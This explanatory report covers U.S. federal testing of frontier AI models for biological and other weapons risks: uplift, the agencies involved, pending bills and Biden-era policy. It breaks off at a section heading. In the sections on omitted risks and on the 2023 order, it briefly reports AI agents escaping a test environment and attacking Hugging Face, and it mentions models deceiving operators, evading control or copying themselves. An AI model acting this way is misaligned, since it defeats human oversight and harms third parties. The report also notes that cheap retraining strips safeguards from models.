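# Biological and other physical risks as a focus of U.S. federal AI evaluation

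## What does it mean to test an AI model for biological and other physical risks?

U.S. federal agencies test advanced AI models to find out whether the models would help someone cause mass physical harm. Biological weapons get the most attention, but the tests also cover chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons (the four are abbreviated CBRN) and attacks on infrastructure such as power grids. Most of the models tested are frontier models, the general-purpose systems that are among the most capable of their time, like the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. Testers give a model questions or tasks, or watch people work with it, and try to judge whether a malicious person would be more dangerous with the model than without it. Testing a model before its developer releases it is called pre-deployment evaluation.

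A center at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, handles much of the federal work. It was called the U.S. AI Safety Institute (AISI) from 2023 to June 2025, then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and has been called CAISSI since autumn 2026. Its mission statement, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, directs the center's evaluations toward "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons." Testers look for a change in what people are able to do, because they can't demonstrate such a risk by letting someone build a weapon.

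### Uplift

That change is called uplift, which is the increase in a person's chance of completing a harmful task with an AI model rather than with other available means, such as web search, textbooks, published papers and knowledgeable colleagues. A chatbot that recites a fact from an undergraduate textbook gives almost no uplift, however alarming the fact looks, because the user could have found it in the textbook.

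Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, described a one-hour exercise in which chatbots gave students with no scientific training leads on dangerous pathogens and on ways of obtaining them. He pointed out that no second group of students attempted the same thing with the internet alone, so the exercise could not show how much the chatbots had added. Experimenters compare groups of similar people, often with random assignment, because one person cannot attempt the same task for the first time both with and without a chatbot.

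Suppose that 1 in 100 novices would complete a task with the internet, and 2 in 100 would complete it with the internet and a model. The relative uplift is a doubling of the success rate, and the absolute uplift is one percentage point. Either figure is misleading without the other. A rise from 40% to 80% is also a doubling, but it means 400 more successes per thousand attempts, while the rise from 1% to 2% means ten more. A rise from 50% to 51% also adds one percentage point, but it hardly changes anything for a defender who already has to plan for 500 successes per thousand attempts.

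Estimating the danger requires not only these two figures but also the number of people who would try and the harm each success would do. If five people try in a decade, an extra percentage point in the chance of success adds 0.05 expected successes. Whether that is negligible depends on whether a success means a local poisoning or a pandemic. Testing a model can't show how many people would try, and there are few past attacks from which to estimate that number.

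The choice of baseline is also open to debate. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a set of draft guidelines for developers, uses the term marginal risk for the additional or novel risk that a model introduces. One way to estimate it with few resources, according to the draft, is to compare the new model with a widely used one whose risks are better understood. This is sensible for a single release but could mislead over many. If last year's chatbot always counts among the "other available means," each new model may show only a small increase in risk over its predecessor, even as the total increase over web search grows large. An uplift figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing its baseline.

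The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, uses "uplift" more loosely, to describe a model increasing a person's knowledge or skills in biology. Someone can learn a great deal from a chatbot and still be unable to finish a task, so a gain in knowledge is weaker evidence than a gain in completed tasks.

### More people, or worse weapons

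How much uplift a model gives depends on who is using it. Novice uplift lets more people do something that specialists already know how to do. Expert uplift lets trained people do something they could not do before, or do it much faster. A chatbot's explanation of a standard technique would be valuable to a beginner, but a professional virologist may gain nothing from it. The AISI draft makes the same point in discussing "counterfactual effect", saying that access to a model matters less when an actor already has a good chance of success by an existing route.

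Sandbrink tied this difference to two kinds of AI. Large language models, the technology inside chatbots, learn from text. He thought their main risk was giving more people access to existing capabilities, because they combine scattered sources, explain things at the user's level and bring up problems the user did not know to ask about. Biological design tools learn from biological data, such as protein or genome sequences, and predict or design biological material. He feared that these tools would increase the maximum harm an attack could cause. Some biologists think that natural pathogens face a trade-off between spreading easily and killing often, and a good enough design tool might get around it. He also thought that more predictable weapons could tempt governments. The United States left the biological weapons it developed in the 1960s out of its war plans, partly because they might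 harm friendly troops.

Sandbrink acknowledged that most of this was speculation and noted that the design tools of 2023 could make only proteins with fairly simple, single functions. AI tools can now do more. In an October 2026 podcast, the policy research institute RAND (2026) described an experiment from earlier that year in which AI models designed entirely new viruses, though these infect bacteria, not people. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of biological AI, cites a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools across 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the four years before. Because the count includes tools of every kind, it measures activity in the field rather than danger.

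Someone still has to make and test the material that an AI tool designs, as the Congressional Research Service points out, and it may not work. This is the main reason people usually discuss design tools as a matter of expert uplift. A novice who obtained a dangerous design would not know what to do with it.

The distinction between chatbots that help novices and design tools that help experts is becoming less clear, however. *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, a commentary from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, argues that some biological models both raise the ceiling of harm and help less capable actors, and that language models can now operate biological models directly. General-purpose models have also begun to do design work themselves. According to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), Anthropic announced in August 2026 that its model Claude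 had designed protein binders, proteins that attach to a chosen target, for 14 targets. Anthropic withheld protein design from general users of its most capable model. Sandbrink had worried most about combining language models with biological design, because it would let more people cause the greater harm that design tools make possible.

Tests still usually focus on how much a model could help a novice. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, reports in a brief on safety thresholds that its field has converged on "non-expert uplift" as the level of biological ability at which a model requires extra precautions. The AISI draft likewise focuses on models as laboratory assistants and leaves specialized tools, such as protein design models, to be measured in other ways.

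### From intent to harm

The work of causing mass harm can be divided broadly into planning (choosing an aim and a means), acquisition of materials and equipment, laboratory work, and delivery. A more detailed list from the Frontier Model Forum puts design before acquisition and adds a last stage, amplification, in which an attacker might use a model to increase the social impact of an attack without changing its physical effect. Steph Guerra, who built up NIST's capacity to test models for national security risks before she moved to RAND, treats help with getting past biosecurity controls as a separate danger from uplift and novel designs. That danger arises mostly at the acquisition stage, where suppliers check orders and customers.

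An attacker has to get through every stage, which limits how much help with any one stage can raise the chance of success. In an invented example, a group has a 50% chance of getting through planning, 20% for acquisition, 10% for laboratory work and 20% for delivery, each assuming the earlier stages succeeded. The overall chance is the product of these, 0.2%. A model that made success in planning certain would raise it to 0.4%. One that raised the laboratory stage from 10% to 40% would bring it to 0.8%, and one that doubled the chance at every stage would raise it sixteenfold, to 3.2%. If the group cannot get the materials at all, the overall chance is zero however much the model helps. A test of planning alone is therefore a poor guide to the overall risk, and so is a single alarming result from the laboratory stage.

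Lack of knowledge is only one of the barriers. The U.S. AI Safety Institute sorts them into technical, operational and motivational barriers. Technical barriers are the scientific difficulties, which a model can help with. Operational barriers include premises, equipment, money, staff and the checks that suppliers make on their customers. A chatbot cannot provide a laboratory, but it may help someone work out how little they could manage with. Coordination is also an operational barrier. Sandbrink, drawing on the history of weapons programs, notes that the difficulty of running large teams in secret held back both the Soviet and the Iraqi efforts. This difficulty will lessen if AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, replace some of the team.

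Motivational barriers are easier to overlook. People hold back from such projects out of moral revulsion, fear of being identified, or a belief that the work is too hard. A model that makes the work look easier could lead more people to try, and more attempts would raise the chance that one succeeds, even if the model gives each person little real help. Measuring uplift per person misses this effect.

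### What nobody writes down

Much laboratory skill is tacit knowledge, meaning knowledge that people do not usually document or cannot easily put into words. Chatbots learn mainly from what people have written, so tacit knowledge is probably the most important point of dispute about what chatbots can do for a would-be attacker.

The standard example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult that tried and failed to make biological weapons. Its lead biologist had a doctorate in virology and, according to Sandbrink, written protocols for a step he needed, but still could not get it to work. In Sandbrink's reading, the biologist lacked someone to tell him why his attempt had failed, and an AI assistant that can troubleshoot experiments might have filled that gap. A skeptic can instead take the story as evidence that documents are not enough, and that a model trained on them will not be enough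 either.

Which reading is right may depend on the kind of tacit knowledge. Sandbrink borrows a classification with three types:

- Somatic knowledge is in the hands, like the practiced use of a pipette. Written advice does little for it.
- "Weak" tacit knowledge consists of small adjustments to a procedure that nobody bothered to publish but that an experienced colleague could explain. A chatbot might well supply these.
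- Communal knowledge comes from bringing several specialties together, and a model with some competence in all of them could partly replace the group.

Somatic knowledge looks like the safest barrier of the three, but it too could weaken. The Congressional Research Service describes autonomous laboratories already in use that run experiments with little or no human participation. The most direct evidence of how strong the remaining barrier is comes from watching people with and without a model attempt real laboratory work. The question is hard to settle by argument or by asking a model written questions.

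### Physical-security risk

Biological misuse is one kind of physical-security risk, which is the risk of harm to bodies or infrastructure through weapons or sabotage. Harm done by content, such as bias or false information, is a separate category. The 2025 AISI draft grouped risks differently, putting CBRN weapons, offensive cyberattacks and abusive sexual imagery together under misuse. Such imagery seriously harms real people, but it is not a physical-security risk.

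Testing an AI model for physical risks means finding out what people could do with it, which is a different job from keeping the model secure. The two are easy to confuse because "physical security" ordinarily means locks, guards and fences. AI companies need those, and they also need to stop thieves from copying the files that contain a model. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* explains that a presidential memorandum known as NSPM-11 directs agencies to work with companies on this sort of protection for data centers. Security and testing are related, since a thief with a stolen model could remove its safeguards.

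An AI model's cyber capability is a physical-security risk insofar as it threatens infrastructure. An attack that shuts down a water plant or a hospital may kill people, whereas one that steals customer records causes no bodily harm. Both kinds of attack require much the same skill, finding and exploiting flaws in software, so testers can't tell from a high score on a hacking test which kind the model would assist. As a result, they can rarely measure the physical risk separately.

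### Who the agencies are, and what "voluntary" means

Four parts of the federal government matter most:

- CAISSI, the NIST center, leads unclassified evaluations of commercial models and is the industry's main point of contact.
- The Department of Energy runs the national laboratories, and its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) maintains the nuclear stockpile and holds the weapons knowledge that goes with it.
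- The Department of Homeland Security works on domestic defense against weapons of mass destruction and, through its cybersecurity agency CISA, on the protection of infrastructure.
- The National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency within the Defense Department, decides which models have cyber capabilities advanced enough to make them "covered frontier models" under Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, as Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) sets out.

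A developer may decline a voluntary evaluation. If it agrees, it gives government testers access to a model, usually under a written agreement. CAISI evaluates American companies' models under such agreements. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* stresses that the June order's framework is expressly voluntary and creates no licensing or pre-clearance regime. A worrying result may persuade a company to delay a release or add protections, but the company doesn't have to pass the test before releasing the model.

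Testers don't need the developer's consent to test an open-weight model, one whose parameters the developer has published so that anyone can run and alter it. CAISI assessed one such model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, after its release in June 2026. Federal testers depend on the developer for access to a closed model, and before its release they have no other way to test it.

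## Why do some policymakers want federal testing to concentrate on these risks?

Members of Congress who want federal testers to concentrate on weapons and sabotage usually speak of "national security" or "extreme risks" rather than physical security. They give good reasons for the government to test AI models for these risks, but weaker reasons for it to test for little else, because several of their reasons apply equally to other risks.

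### A disaster the developer would not pay for

The simplest argument is that a single successful attack could kill very many people. In 2023 Rocco Casagrande, a scientist and former UN weapons inspector, took a dozen test tubes to a White House briefing. According to a RAND commentary, they held ingredients that could cause a deadly pandemic if assembled properly, and a chatbot had given him the recipe. The demonstration was striking, but it did not show how much the chatbot had added, since Casagrande already knew a great deal about weapons.

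In a U.S. Senate letter (2024) to colleagues working on AI legislation, Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King warned that terrorists or hostile governments might one day use AI models to cause widespread harm. They conceded that a determined person could already find much of the necessary information online, but worried about a single tool that would gather it for novices.

*Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats AI as the latest step in a long decline in the people and money needed to make biological weapons. The U.S. program employed around 4,500 people during the Second World War. Aum Shinrikyo had fewer than two dozen technical members in the 1990s, and in 2017 two Canadian scientists recreated an extinct animal virus for about $100,000. The comparison is loose, because Aum's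 program failed and the Canadians were experts doing medical research, but it explains why officials now worry about small groups as well as states.

The case for government testing depends both on how large a disaster could be and on whether developers have enough reason to prevent it themselves. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a 2025 Center for a New American Security report by Egan, Michaels and Withers, argues that companies lack both the security expertise and the commercial incentive to manage such risks in the national interest. An invented example shows the incentive problem. A company worth $100 billion expects to earn $1 billion by releasing a model, and the release adds a 1-in-200 chance of a catastrophe that would cost the world $1 trillion. The expected cost to the world is $5 billion. But the company cannot lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is at most $0.5 billion,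 and the release looks profitable.

Companies have some reason to be careful. Egan and her coauthors point out that the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl held back nuclear energy for decades, and an AI disaster might do the same to the AI industry. But each company would bear only part of that damage and would keep all the revenue from its own release.

This is a good argument for having someone other than the developer test the model. It applies to any harm too large for a company to pay for, whether or not a weapon is involved.

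### Knowledge that only the government has

Some tests also need people whom companies cannot hire. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, wants compulsory government reviews of powerful models. He said in November 2026 that outside testing organizations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Asad Ramzanali of Vanderbilt University made a similar point to the Senate Commerce Committee in July: "Government has biologists, it has nuclear weapons experts." Senator Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that federal agencies and the national laboratories must therefore take the lead, and warned that "AI can design viruses, toxins, biological weapons," according to the committee's *Cantwell Says It’s Essential for Federal Agencies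 to Lead Testing*.

The argument for federal testing is strongest for nuclear weapons. Testers have to know the right answer to a weapon design question to judge a model's answer, and much of that knowledge is secret. Even a list of test questions may be sensitive, because it shows which details matter. Some tests would also put a company's model and secret weapons data on the same computers, and foreign spies would want both. For this reason, *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a Federation of American Scientists memo calling for a much larger CAISI, proposes an isolated and heavily protected facility. It could be fairly small, because by one estimate it would need only 128 to 512 advanced chips, while companies use many thousands for training.

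The case for federal testing is weaker for biology, because most of the relevant science is in published journals and university and nonprofit researchers already write virology tests for AI models. The government's advantage there is probably its knowledge of past weapons programs and what its intelligence agencies have learned about current ones. Private security firms have much of the expertise in hacking. Cantwell and Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, seem to have accepted a mix of federal and private testing. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach* describes their October 2026 letter, which asked that CAISSI, the Energy Department and the national laboratories have enough capacity to test independently for serious national security risks, with qualified private testers working alongside them.

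The government's expertise is also of limited use if the testing center cannot hire people to apply it. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House committee in July 2026 that people with the right skills could easily earn more in the private sector, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

### Risks that a test can show

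NIST's phrase "demonstrable risks" suggests another reason for the focus, which is that these risks can be shown in tests. Testers can give a model a problem in biology or hacking, compare its answer with a known solution, and repeat the test on the next model. The results give officials firmer evidence to act on than a prediction would. Senators Josh Hawley (R-Missouri) and Richard Blumenthal (D-Connecticut) wrote this aim into their *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, whose stated purpose is to have regulators decide "on the basis of empirical testing."

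Testing also allows people who disagree about the future to agree on a procedure. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes promises of the form "if a model can do this, we will take that precaution." Someone who thinks dangerous models are ten years away can sign such a promise along with someone who expects them next year, since the skeptic just expects the condition to be met later. According to the Federation of American Scientists memo, people who doubt particular dangers often still support better evaluations.

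But weapons risks are not obviously easier to test for than the harms this focus leaves out. An experimenter can give a model two identical job applications under different names and see whether it scores them differently, which comes close to observing the harm itself. To assess pandemic risk, testers can use only written questions and harmless laboratory tasks. Hawley and Blumenthal also want empirical testing for loss of control and threats to civil liberties. The word "demonstrable" therefore supports relying on tests, but it doesn't settle which risks officials should test for.

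### Support from both parties

Testing a model for bias or false information means deciding what counts as biased or false, and Republicans and Democrats disagree sharply about both. They can still agree that a chatbot should not help anyone build a biological weapon.

Legislators seldom give this as their reason, but some have written proposals that reflect it. Romney and his colleagues addressed none of the concerns about disinformation, fraud, bias, privacy, elections and jobs in their framework, although they acknowledged them at the start of their letter. The resulting bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, was stricter. Its standards for red-teaming, in which experts act as malicious users, "shall only address" CBRN and cyber risks.

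Some evidence suggests that a narrow list of risks wins over people who dislike regulation. CSIS cites Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, as a staunch opponent of AI rules who nonetheless accepts that bioweapons deserve special attention. In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for H.R. 9363, a bill to write the NIST center into law. However, the bill was easy to support because it keeps testing voluntary, and Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the committee put off the argument about money. Representative Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who sponsored the bill, called its $20 million a year "insufficient." He proposed an amendment for $100 million but withdrew it.

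A narrow focus on biological and other physical risks may make it easier for the two parties to agree, but it isn't the only way to get agreement. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill attracted a sponsor from each party even though it covers civil liberties and jobs.

### A job for the federal government

Defense against terrorists and foreign enemies is a national responsibility. Egan and her coauthors build on this, arguing that the Trump administration's preference for innovation does not reduce the government's duty to protect national security. Whether a risk is a national responsibility matters because states also regulate AI, and Congress has to decide what to leave to them. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, have drafted a framework that would put the testing center into law, add safety provisions for frontier models, and override many state AI laws.

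This argument supports federal testing for weapons risks, but it doesn't show that federal testing should be limited to them. "National security" is a broad term. The text of H.R. 9363 before the House Science Committee (2026) in June covered risks to "national security or economic security" and listed cyber and CBRN threats only as examples. In September, ten House members asked their leaders for legislation to protect critical infrastructure and the financial system, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. Bias is a federal concern as well, since the federal government has enforced laws against discrimination since the 1960s.

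### What the bills would do

The framework that Senators Romney, Reed, Moran and King published in April 2024 would have required a federal license before the release of the largest models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. President Biden's executive order on AI used the same threshold. The framework covered biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. Officials might have licensed a low-risk model for open release and a riskier one only for vetted customers. The senators suggested that this work could go to the Commerce Department, the Energy Department, a new agency, or a committee of agencies like the one that reviews foreign investments.

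In December 2024, Senators Romney, Reed, Moran and King, joined by Maggie Hassan, introduced a milder version of the plan as a bill. A new AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department would design a test for developers to run on their own models. The office would then have 90 days to review a model's safeguards, with a presumption of approval, according to the Office of Senator Maggie Hassan's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*. Romney said the aim was to ensure that the most advanced models "do not pose unchecked chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, or cyber risks." The bill would have covered a biological design tool only if its training had also passed the 10²⁶ threshold, so smaller specialized models would have been exempt. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended, two weeks after the bill was introduced.

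Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would instead have the Energy Department run classified tests to estimate the likelihood of a much longer list of "adverse AI incidents." The list includes weaponization by a foreign adversary or terrorist group, threats to infrastructure, loss of control, AI systems that deceive their operators, and serious erosion of civil liberties, competition or labor markets. The bill does not mention biology. A developer that refused to take part could not release its model and would pay at least $1 million a day. The department would also draw up options for managing superintelligence, up to nationalization. LegisLetter (2025), a bill-tracking site, showed no action on the bill by June 2026 beyond its referral to committee.

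The *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, or S. 3952, would write the NIST center into law without giving it new enforcement powers. Republicans Todd Young and Marsha Blackburn and Democrats Cantwell and John Hickenlooper introduced it in February. Only one of the center's 17 listed functions, examining safeguards and best practices against misuse, concerns CBRN weapons. Others include labeling AI-generated images and listing occupations that need training. An earlier version cleared committee by voice vote in 2024, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*. In November 2026 the Congressional Research Service still described S. 3952 as proposed legislation.

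Gottheimer's American AI Security Act, which he introduced on November 10 with the New York Republican Mike Lawler, would make federal review mandatory for the narrow list of risks. Developers would have to give the NSA access to a model before release, and again after any substantial modification. The NSA would have 30 days to review it, with a possible 30-day extension, and the developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release.

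| Bill | Who would test or review | Risks covered | Compulsory? | Last known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 5616 (Romney and others, 2024) | Developers, under a new Commerce Department office | CBRN and cyber | Yes | Lapsed, January 2025 |
| S. 2938 (Hawley–Blumenthal, 2025) | Energy Department | Weaponization, infrastructure, loss of control, civil liberties, competition, jobs | Yes | In committee |
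| S. 3952 (Young and others, 2026) | NIST center | AI systems in general, with CBRN safeguards as one function | No | In committee |
| H.R. 9363 (Obernolte, 2026) | NIST center | National and economic security, including CBRN and cyber | No | Approved by committee, June 2026 |
| American AI Security Act (Gottheimer–Lawler, 2026) | NSA | Cyber, chemical, biological and radiological | Yes | In committee |

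Any of these five bills will lapse if it does not become law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. The two that focus most exclusively on these risks, S. 5616 and the Gottheimer–Lawler bill, would require developers to participate, and neither has advanced past introduction. The only one of the five to clear a committee would make participation voluntary.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic propose

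The leading companies also put weapons near the top of their lists, but they include other risks. According to the Congressional Research Service, Anthropic's June 2026 policy proposal has four categories: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research and development. Under the proposal, frontier developers would test their models, reduce catastrophic risks, publish their findings, and answer to a government agency. A second part covers preparing society for biological and cyber threats. OpenAI's May 2026 governance framework instead describes the company's own procedures. Its categories are cyber offense, CBRN, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Neither company lists discrimination or job losses.

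Both companies have a stake in the outcome. Rules that deal only with catastrophes would not affect most of their everyday business, including the use of their models in hiring or lending. A large company can also afford compliance costs that might put a smaller one out of business. According to CSIS, Vice President JD Vance has warned that this is a reason to distrust big technology firms when they ask for regulation. The suspicion fits Anthropic less well, since its earlier *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* would have exempted startups and very small companies. Warnings about a model's dangers also partly advertise its abilities, and developers benefit when people believe that their models are powerful.

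These interests are a reason to have government testers check what companies report about their own models. But the focus on weapons also has supporters who don't sell AI, so the companies' interests are a weak reason to reject it.

### What the focus leaves out

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) praised the senators for taking on extreme risks but objected that they had considered only misuse. An AI system that its operators cannot control might cause a catastrophe even if everyone using it means well. Testing whether a model would help a terrorist does not measure this risk.

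The objection has grown stronger since then. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Obernolte called this a "loss of control" and said that it "just underscores the urgency of CAISI's mission," although his bill names cyber and CBRN threats but not loss of control. By November, 26 House members, seven of them Republicans, had formed a caucus on AI safety. *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) quotes its founders on "catastrophic misuse, loss of control over advanced systems, and threats to national security."

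Others object that this focus neglects more ordinary harms. *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2025) presented the senators' bill as a matter of civil liberties and labor protections as well as national security. A model that treats job applicants unfairly may affect millions of people, and it is much more likely to do that than to help start a pandemic.

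Defenders of the focus reply that it was never meant to exclude other risks. The 2024 letter described its framework as "in addition to, not at the exclusion of" proposals on other risks, and the later bill would have required a study of new and unforeseen risks every two years. Defenders also argue that testers have little money, so it is reasonable to begin with harms that nobody can undo. Congress gave CAISI up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, while the Federation of American Scientists memo estimates that an adequate center would cost $67 million to $155 million a year. A court can compensate someone who lost a job to a biased model, and the developer can correct the model, but there is no comparable remedy for a pandemic.

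These replies are fairly convincing for discrimination, provided that another agency deals with it, but not for loss of control. That risk could also be catastrophic and irreversible, the developer would not suffer all of the harm, and after July 2026 it is hard to call the risk speculative. A center that could fund only a few kinds of test would still have good reason to include tests for loss of control.

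### Risks that appear after release

Before release, testers can find only what they think to look for. Users may later connect the model to new tools or discover abilities that nobody tested. Someone may retrain an open-weight model, and CSIS reports that users have already undone one safeguard in a biological design tool this way. Other harms, such as a gradual loss of jobs, would not show up in any laboratory test. If "demonstrable" means demonstrated in advance, it excludes all of these risks.

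Egan and her coauthors raise a related objection to waiting for proof. Protective measures take time to develop, so a government that waits for complete evidence may have none ready when it needs them. The objection is serious if "demonstrable" refers to harm that has already happened, but that reading would also rule out a biological focus, since the case for it rests on attacks that have not taken place. The word makes more sense as a reference to capability, where testers show that a model can do something dangerous and officials act before anyone uses it that way.

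This answers the complaint about waiting but not the one about surprises, which some proposals address by adding to the test. Gottheimer and Lawler would require a new review after a model is substantially modified, although this would not cover changes that users make to a published model. Egan and her coauthors want the government to rehearse its response to AI incidents and study each incident afterward. Both ideas would cost money and assume that someone keeps monitoring a model after its release.

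### Delay and innovation

David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead official on AI and still an adviser, has had the most visible success in limiting what testers may demand. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* reports, citing an unnamed source, that he and another official pushed for the language in the June 2026 order that rules out mandatory licensing. He also won a testing window of only 30 days and kept the framework voluntary when others wanted it compulsory. Trump had canceled a stricter version the month before, saying it could hurt American competitiveness. Vance had warned in 2025 that excessive restriction would mean "paralyzing one of the most promising technologies we have seen in generations."

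Delaying a model's release for testing has drawbacks. If a company expects its new model to lead the market for six months, a 90-day review uses up half of that lead, while a 30-day review uses a sixth. Patients and researchers also wait longer for any benefits from the model. An understaffed office would lengthen the delay because models would queue for review, so critics of testing also have a reason to want any testing center properly funded.

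Supporters reply that a narrow focus limits the burden of testing, since testers who look for a few grave dangers can finish sooner and leave most models alone. Their bills also contain other concessions, such as the presumption of approval in S. 5616. The Gottheimer–Lawler bill would let a developer release a model if the government failed to finish its review on time. This protects companies from slow reviews, but the riskiest model could be released untested if the NSA fell behind.

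Egan and her coauthors go further and argue that managing risk helps innovation by sustaining public trust. Their comparison with nuclear power only partly supports this. Accidents turned the public against reactors, but heavy regulation also made reactors slow and expensive to build, and Sacks could just as easily cite the effects of regulation. How much a review would delay AI depends on how long it takes, how many models it covers and whether developers may release a model during testing.

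## How much of this focus was already Biden-era policy?

Most of this focus was already Biden-era policy. President Biden wrote biological weapons into federal AI policy in October 2023. A year later he gave the testing center a list of risks that the Trump administration repeated almost word for word when it renamed the center in June 2025. However, President Trump ended a requirement that developers report on their most powerful models, and his officials dropped or reversed much of the work on bias, false content and international cooperation that had accompanied the weapons testing.

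### The 2023 executive order

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the order's 36-page text in the Federal Register, covers fraud, discrimination, disinformation, job losses and weak competition as well as national security. But it defines the models of greatest concern in terms of weapons, hacking and loss of control.

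They called these models "dual-use foundation models," meaning general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that do well, or could easily be modified to do well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The drafters gave three examples of such tasks: "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to CBRN weapons, which describes novice uplift without using the term; powerful automated hacking; and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards. Paul Scharre explained in notes on the order from the Center for a New American Security, CNAS (2023), that this was because a few hundred dollars' worth of extra training can often remove a model's refusals.

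Biden then used the Defense Production Act, which gives presidents special powers over private industry, to have the Commerce Department require reports from companies that were developing such models or intended to. Companies had to describe their training plans, say who held the model's parameters and how they protected them, and hand over the results of red-teaming. NIST was to write guidance on red-teaming. Until it did, companies had to report any tests they had run on four subjects:

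- whether the model made biological weapons easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use
- whether it could find and exploit software flaws
- whether it could use software to influence real or virtual events
- whether it could copy or spread itself

Chemical and nuclear weapons were missing from this interim list, so biology had a special place in federal AI policy from the start.

The order required companies to report the tests they ran, but it did not require them to run any, and no official had to approve a model before release.

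Until Commerce chose other criteria, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as genomes, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. The order also covered computing clusters with a theoretical maximum of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. At that speed, training would reach the general threshold in about 12 days and the biological one in 17 minutes. The drafters did not explain the gap, but biological design tools need much less computing power than chatbots, so the general threshold would probably have missed them.

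The lower threshold fit poorly with the order's own definition, which required a model to be "trained on broad data" and useful "across a wide range of contexts." A model trained on genomes does not clearly meet either condition, so a developer could have argued that the duty did not apply to it. Computing power is also a crude measure of danger. The U.S. AI Safety Institute later acknowledged that the amount of computing, data and parameters in a model has "an uncertain relationship" to its capabilities and misuse risks. Still, the threshold was a binding federal rule aimed specifically at biological models, and the Trump administration's 2025 policies contained no comparable rule.

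Biden also gave several departments work on CBRN threats, "with a particular focus on biological weapons." Homeland Security had 180 days to study how people might misuse AI to make CBRN weapons and to recommend how to regulate or oversee the models, including through required safety evaluations. The Defense Department had to commission a National Academies study of AI and biosecurity, including the risks of training AI on the government's pathogen data. The Energy Department had 270 days to plan and start building tools to test whether a model's outputs posed nuclear, biological, chemical or infrastructure threats. Agencies had to check their data for anything that could help with CBRN weapons, and the White House science office had to write a framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA.

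Infrastructure regulators had to assess every year whether using AI made sectors such as energy more vulnerable to breakdowns, physical attacks and cyberattacks. These assessments mostly concerned the AI that operators install. The Energy Department's tools came closer to measuring whether an attacker could use AI against a power plant.

### An institute for safety in general

The Commerce Department announced the AI Safety Institute in the same week. The Department of Commerce (2023) said the institute would support standards for the safety, security and testing of AI models, develop standards for authenticating AI-generated content, and give researchers places to test for "emerging AI risks." It would also work with similar bodies in allied countries, starting with Britain's. The department did not single out any kind of weapon.

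The institute's strategy was just as general. In May 2024 the Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* listed three goals: advancing the science of AI safety, spreading good practice, and supporting the institutions and people working on it. Raimondo announced a network of safety institutes that would include Britain, Japan, Canada, Singapore, South Korea and the European Union's AI Office.

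In August 2024 the institute signed voluntary memorandums of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI that promised it access to each company's major new models before and after release. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute and the companies would study how to evaluate capabilities and risks and how to reduce those risks, and the institute would work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements. Biden's reporting rule applied to every developer above the threshold, but his administration tested models with the developers' consent, as Trump's does.

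By the order's first anniversary, the Department of Commerce had completed pre-deployment testing of one new advanced model and assembled a consortium of about 280 members to work on AI safety.

### Who was to test for what

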